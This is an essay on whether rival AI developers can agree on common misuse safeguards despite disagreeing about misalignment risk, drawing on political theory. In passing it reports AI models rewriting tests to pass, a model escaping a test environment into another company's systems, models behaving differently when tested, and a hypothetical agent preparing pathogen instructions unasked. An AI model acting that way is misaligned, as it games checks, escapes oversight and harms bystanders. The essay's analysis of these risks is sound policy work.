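# Common misuse safeguards among AI developers who disagree about misalignment risk

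## What AI developers agree and disagree about

Misuse safeguards are measures AI companies take to make it harder for a person to get dangerous help from a model. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, vet customers, and protect the model's files from theft. Common safeguards matter most among frontier developers, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. These developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete hard with each other, and so far each has mostly written its own rules.

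The leaders of AI companies hold very different views of what could go wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). A few days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) also quotes Huang calling AI safety "paramount". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta finds the talk of doom surprising, but Meta and Anthropic have both published policies on models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

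Companies that disagree about whether a model might escape human control all say they guard against people who would use one to do harm. Can they agree on common standards for doing so? If they can, would those standards give the public a useful minimum of protection, or only restate what nobody disputed?

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means using an AI model to deliberately cause harm. For example, someone with no laboratory training might get a model to talk him through growing a pathogen.

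A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the model might rewrite the tests instead.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using other software) might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and keep working there.

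Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person intends the harm. Most misalignment falls far short of loss of control. A model that rewrites tests, for example, is a nuisance that the programmer can switch off. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from "malicious use", which covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The resulting harms can still overlap. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) describes the two broad routes to catastrophe that experts worry about, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, and both include biological weapons.

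### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more than a dozen leading companies followed after signing a set of commitments at the Seoul AI summit. When the forum wrote this, all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had a framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

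The frameworks follow an if-then pattern. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, the company must examine it more closely and strengthen its safeguards, even though the model has not hurt anyone and may never do so. Meta, for instance, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that could help turn a plan for a biological weapon into a real one. The company then decides whether the risk that remains with the new safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. If not, the framework may call for a pause.

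This pattern lets a company commit itself before the danger exists. People who disagree about whether a model will reach some level of ability can still agree on what to do if it does. But people still have to choose the level and judge the safeguards.

### How likely the leaders think loss of control is

The bluntest statements come from Anthropic. In September 2026 its head of alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The estimate, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, at about 20%; Scribner lists both estimates. Anthropic also told investors in a leaked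 prospectus for its stock-market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, takes this line from a Reuters report. Companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the line is weak evidence of how likely such harm is.

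Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking alongside Amodei at the Security Council, said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," but did not give a probability.

Huang rejects the numbers as well as the conclusion. Asked on a podcast about an estimate of 10% to 20% by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, he answered that the figure was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) adds that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) similarly objects that a figure like 10% lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Huang and Shendruk are right about the figures, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. People who offer percentages also mean different events, including extinction, the collapse of civilization, and the loss of human control over society. But the lack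 of data is also a reason to reject an estimate of zero.

Zuckerberg gives no estimate. In July 2026 he argued that no single superintelligence, meaning an AI beyond human ability, could be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, named "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and described a different danger, that one company or government ends up holding the technology alone. The newsletter Platformer objected that this turns safety into a question of who has power, when the question is whether anyone can control the systems. That is a fair reading of the essay's emphasis, though it does not show that Zuckerberg thinks loss of control is impossible.

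Zuckerberg's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, sounds much closer to Amodei. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) contrasts the post with Zuckerberg's essay. The two men don't directly contradict each other, since Wang was writing about self-improvement without limits and pointed out that Zuckerberg wants laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead. Still, any description of "Meta's view" of misalignment needs to specify whether it is Zuckerberg's or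 Wang's.

The evidence on Google DeepMind and Microsoft comes from their published frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a section on "deceptive alignment", which it defines as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. Such passages show that a company considered a risk worth preparing for, but not how probable its leaders think it is. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets its own capability thresholds, does not show this either, and it would be wrong to infer from it that the company's leaders are alarmed or unconcerned.

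### How soon it could come

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Huang's estimate of zero is for 2030, while the estimate from Anthropic's head of alignment science runs to about 2036. Both could be sincere and even correct, since a danger that arrived in 2034 would be consistent with both. Huang's estimate conflicts more sharply with a statement by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

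No one in this dispute needs to think that present models could cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not. Scribner lists the abilities that would have to improve first: planning over long periods, hiding actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Some of these have since improved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People could discover and stop that intrusion, which is still far from an AI that nobody can shut down, but it is relevant to two of the abilities on Scribner's list.

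The supposed optimists and pessimists about the danger from very capable systems agree more than they seem to about how soon those systems will arrive. Zuckerberg's essay opens with people using superintelligence "in the next few years". Wang thinks that what humanity does in the next year will have great consequences. Altman told Axios that models were developing faster than people could anticipate. A belief in slow progress therefore cannot explain Zuckerberg's relaxed attitude to loss of control.

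### Whether ordinary engineering will prevent it

In a post of 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that companies already have every reason to solve the alignment problem. People won't want agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind its competitors. Laboratories also face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking anyone else to do the same.

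Huang makes a similar argument by comparing AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, at a conference on the same day, Huang said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia then released its Open Agent Safety Platform at the end of September. One part confines an agent to an isolated environment and limits its access to files, networks and passwords. Another part runs on separate hardware, monitors the agent from outside, and can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to leave. Nvidia said that this could have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face.

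Amodei, who spoke at the same conference, also brought up the car industry but drew a different lesson, that when one manufacturer has an accident, the others should check their own vehicles before blaming it. He wants the industry to pace itself by slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He has said he does not favour a complete halt, but he argued that even a freeze would sacrifice less than people assume, since companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could give. Altman and Musk also called for pacing that month; Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg did not.

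Zuckerberg's argument works well for faults that customers can see, such as an agent booking the wrong flight, because these soon drive users away. It works less well for a model that behaves properly only when someone is watching, and Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at telling tests from real use. It also works less well when the victims aren't customers, as when OpenAI's agent harmed Hugging Face, a bystander. Liability can in principle cover bystanders, if someone is left to sue and money can compensate for the damage. Those conditions hold for ordinary accidents but not for the outcome Amodei fears, so he and Zuckerberg can agree about almost every everyday incident and still disagree about whether incentives are enough.

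Huang is closer to the others than his 0% figure suggests. Weeks before the CBS interview, he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Later in September, he argued that if laboratories insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). He accepts that nobody should build a machine that nobody can control, but he doesn't believe anyone is building one. He has accused Altman and Amodei of having ulterior motives for their warnings, while Hong points out that full speed sells Nvidia's chips. Because every party has something to sell, examining their motives won't settle the disagreement.

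### Why misuse is easier to agree on

Misuse involves a person whose purpose everyone recognizes, such as a terrorist who wants a nerve agent. Developers can try to stop him without a theory of what goes on inside a model, so Huang and Amodei can both understand the threat even though they disagree about misalignment.

Misuse also has precedents. The Frontier Model Forum says that chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats have a history, while dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI is "entirely novel" and lacks established ways of assessing it. The break-ins of 2026 have since provided some precedent for such behaviour, though a mild one. Weapons have a long history, and treaties ban biological and chemical ones. Most countries punish computer intrusion, and police forces, intelligence services, health authorities and cybersecurity agencies are already responsible for preventing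 such attacks. A developer that detects someone planning a poisoning knows whom to contact, but it is much less clear whom it should contact about a model that hides its intentions.

The historical record also makes misuse risk easier to measure. Experts in weapons and computer security can write down the steps of an attack, and testers can then measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model's help than with other available tools, such as a search engine and a textbook. These tests are costly and their results are often unclear. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. But the companies could agree on what they were testing for. Hidden aims are harder to test for, because a model that had them might recognize the test and behave well during it.

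A chief executive who believes in both risks might still prefer to warn about misuse rather than misalignment. Warning about misuse implies that the company's product is powerful and that bad people exist, which customers won't hold against the company. If the company warns about misalignment, it admits that its product may not do what it was built to do, and it invites replies like Huang's, that the laboratories should be shut down.

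Scribner reproduces a survey in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts for the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. The estimates were 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 21.5% for "dangerous AI capabilities", a category broader than loss of control. These figures are as doubtful as any others in this field, but they suggest that developers find misuse easier to agree on for reasons that have little to do with its probability.

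### Four depths of agreement

"We agree about misuse" can mean at least four things, and the later ones ask a company to give up more.

At the shallowest level, developers agree on which risks to list. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in looking united, reports an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. But it found only that each member's framework covers "two or more" of these areas, so two companies' frameworks could have just one in common.

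Developers could go further and adopt the same thresholds, so that the same ability in a model would trigger stronger safeguards at every company. Similar wording would not be enough. One company may test whether a model knows as much biology as a person with a doctorate, while another tests whether a beginner could finish a weapon with its help, and the same model could reach one company's threshold but not the other's. Developers would also have to agree on what to measure the risk against. The forum describes two approaches: a company can hold to a fixed standard set at some date, or it can count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available. A fixed standard puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are careless. Counting only added risk lets each company justify its release by pointing to the previous one, so the accepted level of danger gradually rises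 without anyone deciding to raise it.

Third, developers could agree on how well safeguards must work once a model has crossed a threshold. Such a standard might require that skilled testers fail to get usable instructions out of the model within a set number of hours. The existing frameworks that the forum quotes are far less specific. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" them. The three companies could meet these tests with safeguards of very different strength. A common standard would be hardest to meet for developers of open-weight models, because anyone can download and run these models and alter their trained parameters to remove refusals.

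The deepest agreement would be to accept the same outside checks, with evaluators who have comparable access to every company's models and apply the same tests. Altman has endorsed Amodei's idea of independent evaluators with "employee-like access", Zuckerberg calls independent evaluators "industry best practice", and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 mentions them too. But in Zuckerberg's version, each laboratory can hire its own. Meta has also promised its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing a model, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). That board could hold Meta to the criteria it approves, but it couldn't tell anyone whether they are as strict as Anthropic's. For that, the two companies would have to let the same people examine both sets of criteria.

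## The case for agreeing on misuse first

The case for settling misuse standards now doesn't require Huang to accept Amodei's forecast, or Amodei to abandon it. It runs like this:

1. Biological, chemical and cyber attacks could do enormous harm, and AI models may already make them easier.
2. Companies can support the same rule against such attacks for different reasons.
3. If they wait until they also agree about misalignment, people go without protection that they could have had in the meantime.
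4. Companies that work together on misuse build trust and institutions, which they can later use for harder problems.

The conclusion is that companies should agree on misuse standards now and leave their disagreement about misalignment unresolved. Someone who worries only about terrorism could accept this without believing that such an agreement would build trust. The prospect of building trust matters more to people like Amodei, who fear loss of control and want to know how an agreement about pathogens would help prevent it.

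### What waiting costs

The Frontier Model Forum looks for four features when choosing which risks belong in a safety framework. The model must increase the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe, there must be a credible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. To indicate scale, the forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

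Delay is dangerous mainly because the harm could be sudden. The forum warns that such harms typically come without adequate warning signs, so a company that waits for a first attack may have no time to respond. It is less certain how near the danger is. In 2025, some companies' tests could not rule out that their models would help novices, but those companies had not shown that any model did.

The dispute about misalignment could go on for years, since there are no past cases to calculate from and the clearest proof that Amodei is right would be a disaster. If common standards would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% to 1.5%, to use invented numbers, then each year without them leaves that chance half a percentage point higher than it could be. This is true whether the chance of losing control of AI is zero or 25%, so developers don't have to agree on that chance to see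 that waiting is dangerous.

The case for agreeing on misuse first depends on how much a common standard would add to existing safeguards, and on whether it would make a later agreement on misalignment less likely. Most frontier developers already refuse and filter dangerous requests, so the standard would add only what they don't already do. Most of that improvement would come from the companies with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker can choose which model to ask. A later agreement might become less likely if governments took the first one to mean that the problem was under control.

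### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He answered that they can accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook, and he called this an overlapping consensus.

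Rawls's model case has three kinds of citizen. One belongs to a religion that teaches toleration. Another follows Kant or Mill and derives the same liberties from a general philosophy of how people should live. A third starts from no wider doctrine and thinks that, under reasonably good conditions, these political values usually outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

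He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, using the example of a treaty between two states with opposed aims. They draft the treaty so that neither gains by breaking it and both know this. Each keeps it out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties, but is ready to break it if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could tolerate each other only as a modus vivendi, because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Whichever side came to dominate would have stopped tolerating the other.

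One test of an overlapping consensus is whether a group would still support the agreement if it grew strong enough to do without it. A group in such a consensus would, because it accepts the principles on moral grounds and not as the best bargain available.

Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy, and it is a stretch to apply his idea to filters on chatbots. But he also wrote that, inside a stable framework of institutions, groups may often reach a less demanding "working consensus" because their interests happen to converge. AI companies could do the same without sharing any moral outlook if the law around them were firm enough, but at present it isn't. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that Donald Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and that Congress is at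 an impasse.

### Agreeing on what to do

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. For instance, two judges might agree that the police need a warrant to search a phone, though one cares most about privacy and the other about limiting the state. If people in a dispute disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this makes a society more stable and lets people who differ deeply show each other respect.

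People can also agree on an abstract formula while disputing how it applies. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. Agreements on such formulas let people write a constitution, and agreements on particular practices let them live under it. AI companies already have many formulas, including OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Vague phrases can work in a constitution because courts later decide what they mean, but no court does this for safety frameworks. A useful misuse standard would therefore have to be an agreement on particulars, such as which requests to block and how to test the filter.

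Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They hoped to bring together scholars working on present harms, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and scholars working on the long-term effects of much more capable AI. Stix and Maas thought that people might be overstating the gap between the two camps, and that even a real gap need not prevent cooperation. They proposed that the camps choose particular policy projects that served both, while keeping their separate perspectives, so that each would have more effect on policy than it would alone. One historical case they cited was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

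They admitted that such an agreement could be brittle, was a stopgap, and might stay too vague to be much use. These problems look worse for companies than for scholars. A researcher who signs a joint proposal gives up very little, but a company that adopts a strict filter may lose customers to a competitor with a looser one. The company therefore has more reason to leave the agreement, and more reason to keep the wording vague while it stays.

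In November 2025, two groups of forecasters published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. One group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while the other expects it to bring gradual change, as electricity did. Both groups still wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models regularly, and governments to build their own expertise.

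The same essay is evidence against the view that misalignment has to be left out. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Leaving open how fast AI would develop was enough to let them agree on precautions against misalignment too.

### One rule and three companies

Suppose three frontier developers, each worried about a different risk, adopt a common rule on dangerous pathogens. Each company screens requests about a shared list of pathogens and blocks any that ask how to grow, alter or release one, unless they come from a researcher whose identity it has verified.

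The first company is worried about extinction. An engineered pandemic is one of the few things that could kill a large part of humanity, and the company cares little whether a person or a misaligned model starts it. The company would turn away many honest students to stop one attacker, so it wants a long list and a strict filter.

Another company is worried about liability. If someone used its model in an attack, the victims' families could sue, and a common standard would let the company argue in court that it had taken the same care as its competitors. Real companies have reason to worry about lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face, as Duball reports. Neither example concerns pathogens, so they don't show that any company adopted biological filters because of liability.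 A company with this worry would want a precise rule, since it may have to prove that it complied, and a short one, since each extra duty is another it could breach.

The last company wants government contracts. It expects that no ministry will buy from a supplier whose model helped a terrorist, and that a recognized standard will help it win bids. It favours careful checks on customers and an exemption for government laboratories that study pathogens to defend against them.

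So all three can sign, though each would have written the rule differently. If each has a veto, the result will be close to what the least willing of them accepts, which the political scientist Arild Underdal called the least ambitious programme.

The companies may have something like an overlapping consensus on the rule's aim and a modus vivendi on how much effort to put into it. Only the company worried about extinction supports the rule for a reason that Rawls would clearly count as moral. But the people who run the other two presumably also think that mass murder is wrong, and nobody had to bargain with them over that. Their commercial motives determine how far they will go to prevent it by refusing biologists' requests, using engineers' time and delaying releases.

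Sunstein's term, "incompletely theorized agreement", describes this agreement better than either of Rawls's terms. The companies accept one rule and a thin explanation, that a company shouldn't help strangers make pathogens, and don't try to agree on the rest. But such an agreement can last for centuries or collapse in a week, and Rawls's test is still the better guide to which will happen.

### When a reason lapses

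If a legislature made only the attacker liable for an attack, and not the company whose model he used, a company that had adopted the rule for fear of lawsuits would lose its reason for it. It might keep the filter anyway, since it has already paid for it and removing it would look terrible. It might also announce that it is leaving, and then everyone would at least know. It would be more dangerous if the company kept the rule on paper but stopped updating the filter as attackers found ways around it, because it would appear to comply until somebody tested the filter.

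The damage could then spread. Rawls assumed that people will do their part in a fair arrangement if they have reasonable assurance that others will too. Biologists tired of refusals would switch to the company whose filter is getting worse, and the company that wants government contracts might ask why it should keep losing these customers. The company worried about extinction would keep its safeguards longest. It would pass Rawls's test, but attackers could use a competitor's model.

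Real companies have several reasons for their safeguards, so they are less likely than these imaginary ones to drop them. Anthropic warned investors about both catastrophe and lawsuits in the same prospectus, and a court ruling that removed the worry about lawsuits would leave the worry about catastrophe. Having different motives also protects the group. If every company screened for pathogens only because it believed a forecast of extinction, one convincing refutation could end all the screening.

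Companies and governments can also make a rule binding while the reasons for it still hold. Rawls valued constitutional rights partly because they take some questions off the political agenda, so that nobody reopens them each time power shifts. A law on screening would do the same on a smaller scale. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves room for such a law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." For now the steps are voluntary, and a signatory that no longer has reason to follow them can stop without a penalty.

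### New cases

An agreement without shared reasons may also fail in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a user sets an agent to work in an automated laboratory. The agent reads hundreds of harmless papers, works out how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and prepares to send the instructions to the laboratory's machines. Nobody asked it to do this, so there was no request to screen. People usually decide whether a rule covers a new case by asking what the rule is for, and here one company would say preventing extinction, another avoiding lawsuits, and another keeping government customers.

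Sunstein's reply is to focus on the specific case. The companies need to decide only whether to stop this agent from sending these instructions, and all three would probably say yes, even if they disagree about what the rule is for. They might add a modest explanation, such as that an unverified user shouldn't be able to use an agent to get what the filter would have denied him directly. They could then compare the next case with this one. Lawyers in common-law countries have built whole areas of law through such comparisons, often without agreeing on an underlying theory.

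This is a good reply for courts, which must decide the cases before them and whose decisions can bind later judges. AI companies have no equivalent body. According to 央视新闻's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report from Chinese state television, the companies in the September accord will meet regularly to work on standards. These meetings could become a place to settle new cases but, unlike most court cases, they can end without a decision.

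Rawls held that an agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh the evidence when they apply them. Three companies could all promise to block dangerous instructions about pathogens, and each could then find, using its own test, that its model gives none. They would also need to agree on what counts as dangerous help and who measures it.

The reply also gets weaker as cases move from misuse towards misalignment. If the user in the laboratory wanted the pathogen, he was misusing the model, but if the agent produced it for reasons that nobody intended, the model was misaligned, and the companies had agreed to leave misalignment open. They could still agree to stop the instructions, but would find it much harder to agree on how much to spend looking for other agents that behave this way, because that depends on how common each company thinks such agents are.

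### How cooperation could build trust

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could develop into a deeper commitment. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, but over generations many came to value it. He explained this partly by how loosely most people hold their wider beliefs. They become attached to an arrangement that works, and if they later notice that it conflicts with their religion or philosophy, they may well adjust those beliefs rather than reject the arrangement. People also come to trust others whom they can see trying to do their part, and this trust grows the longer the cooperation succeeds. Rawls suggested that even the doctrine of damnation may have softened this way, since it is hard to believe that people with whom one has long cooperated fairly are going to hell.

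Something similar could happen between AI companies on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum says developers already have forums for voluntarily disclosing risks to one another. A security team that receives a useful warning from a competitor has a reason to send one back, and both teams learn whom to call. If one of them later finds a model that hides its intentions, it can use the same contacts. The September accord, which Zuckerberg described as "a start", has internal controls that cover the alignment of models as well as their capabilities.

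This kind of trust requires each company to see what the others are doing, but much of the work on safeguards is secret for good reason, since publishing a filter's weaknesses helps attackers. Failures are more likely to become public. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Competitors learn something about OpenAI's reliability from this report, but they have no comparable information about the times when OpenAI acted on its staff's concerns.

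Time is a bigger problem. Rawls had in mind a process that takes generations, while Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. Companies might reach agreement faster than churches did, because they don't believe that salvation depends on the outcome. The forecasters who wrote for Asterisk did move faster. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. By November they were working together on measurements that would show which group's forecast was coming true. But they were a handful of researchers who weren't selling competing products, so they had much less reason to distrust one another than AI companies have.

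## The case that such an agreement covers only the least disputed risks

AI companies compete for the same customers, and each can refuse to sign a common standard. Critics therefore expect the drafters to leave out whatever any company disputes, so that all of them sign. The companies would then promise only to stop terrorists from misusing AI, which none of them disputes and most already try to do. Signing would look like progress on AI safety, but it wouldn't commit any company to do anything about a model that escapes human control.

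Parts of this argument have prominent supporters. After the White House accord of September 2026, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society called instead for "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Rugaber and colleagues report that the computer scientist Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". In November, ten AI companies signed the Paris Call declaration, which the French safety group CeSIA said lacked teeth. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits.

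People made similar complaints after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". According to the Deccan Herald, he wanted governments to turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into requirements. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that "the age of polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments must end".

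These critics mostly object that the promises are voluntary, and they would presumably object just as much to a voluntary promise about loss of control. The complaint that companies settle on misuse because it is easy goes further and combines three claims. An agreement on misuse may add nothing, because companies promise what they already do. It may draw staff, money and political attention away from work on loss of control. It may also reassure people that companies are safe while nobody manages the disputed risk.

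Each claim needs different evidence, and each of the first two makes the other less likely. If companies sign and then change nothing, complying takes very little work, so the agreement can't draw many engineers away from alignment. But an agreement that adds nothing could still reassure people, and critics have the most reason to fear that combination.

### The least ambitious programme

Underdal's idea comes from the study of international negotiations. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) set out his three assumptions in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, each state judges the options by their expected consequences, and each cares only about its own gains and losses. If the states also consider a rule purely on its own merits, they will agree only on measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

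AI companies fit these assumptions fairly well, since no company can outvote another. Suppose four of them negotiate over how many hours of attack by skilled testers a pathogen filter must withstand. If the most each will accept is 200, 100, 40 and 10 hours, the standard is 10 hours. The same reasoning applies to which risks the standard covers. A company that puts the chance of losing control of AI at zero has no reason to accept a burdensome measure against it, so its limit for that risk may be zero hours.

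But the least willing company may agree to do more than it does now. Perhaps it tests its filter for only 5 hours because each extra refusal sends customers to a rival. It might agree to 10 hours, or even 30, if its rivals had to do the same. Underdal's law therefore predicts a weak agreement, though even a weak one may improve on current practice.

Hovi and Sprinz describe several ways in which states have escaped the law. One is to leave out a reluctant party whose participation isn't essential. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. The Paris Call likewise went ahead without Google or Meta. But the ten companies that signed still did not agree on any risk limits, perhaps because they were also a mixed group, ranging from Anthropic to the video company Synthesia.

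States can also win agreement to a stricter standard by compensating reluctant parties. In the 1980s Britain was the least willing member of the European Community to limit pollution from large power plants and other big furnaces. The other members compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it eventually made concessions. A government could similarly offer contracts to AI companies that accept a stricter standard. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every member had a veto. They succeeded after the Community moved to majority voting, which AI companies don't have.

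Finally, a veto can protect an existing rule. If repeal needs everyone's consent, the rule's strongest supporter can block it. This doesn't help with a voluntary pledge, because a company that dislikes the pledge can leave.

### Depth of cooperation

States keep most of their treaties, and by the 1990s some scholars had concluded from this that punishing violations matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same low number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse may play easier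 pieces, such as Haydn rather than Mahler, and counting mistakes won't reveal this.

States rarely put much effort into negotiating treaties they expect to break, so high compliance may mean only that the treaties required little. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps tariffs at 20%, for example, has no depth for a country that was going to charge 15% anyway.

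Nobody can observe what an AI company would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes: the situation when the parties signed and the trend before then. The trend is the better guide for AI because several companies were already adding biological safeguards in 2025. Comparing only with the situation at signing could credit an agreement with improvements that companies would have made anyway.

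Comparing a standard with present practice can also understate its depth. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. A standard that only holds a company to its present practice has some depth if the company would otherwise have kept weakening its safeguards.

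Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishments because each party has more to gain by cheating. In their model, two states would each charge a 100% tariff if they didn't cooperate. To sustain a 5% cut, each state needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts require longer retaliation, and even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the numbers they chose for the model, but only the pattern matters for AI.

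AI companies can't easily punish one another for breaking a misuse standard. A state can respond to a broken trade treaty by raising its own tariffs, but an AI company that responded by loosening its own filter would help attackers, even if it might win back some customers. A company that joined because it feared extinction would be unlikely to threaten that. Punishment would have to come from a court, a regulator or a large customer. The White House accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Even perfect compliance would therefore be weak evidence of how much the companies had changed.

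### Whether it adds anything

The claim that companies sign only what they already do has some direct support. Rugaber and colleagues found that some steps in the White House accord were ones the companies already took in some form or had promised before. This finding doesn't cover the other steps, and a company that had only promised a step might still have to start taking it.

The companies' own frameworks suggest that a common standard could add a good deal. Stelling and colleagues at the organization SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. So even a standard made up entirely of commitments that at least one company had already made would require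 every company, including Anthropic, to do more.

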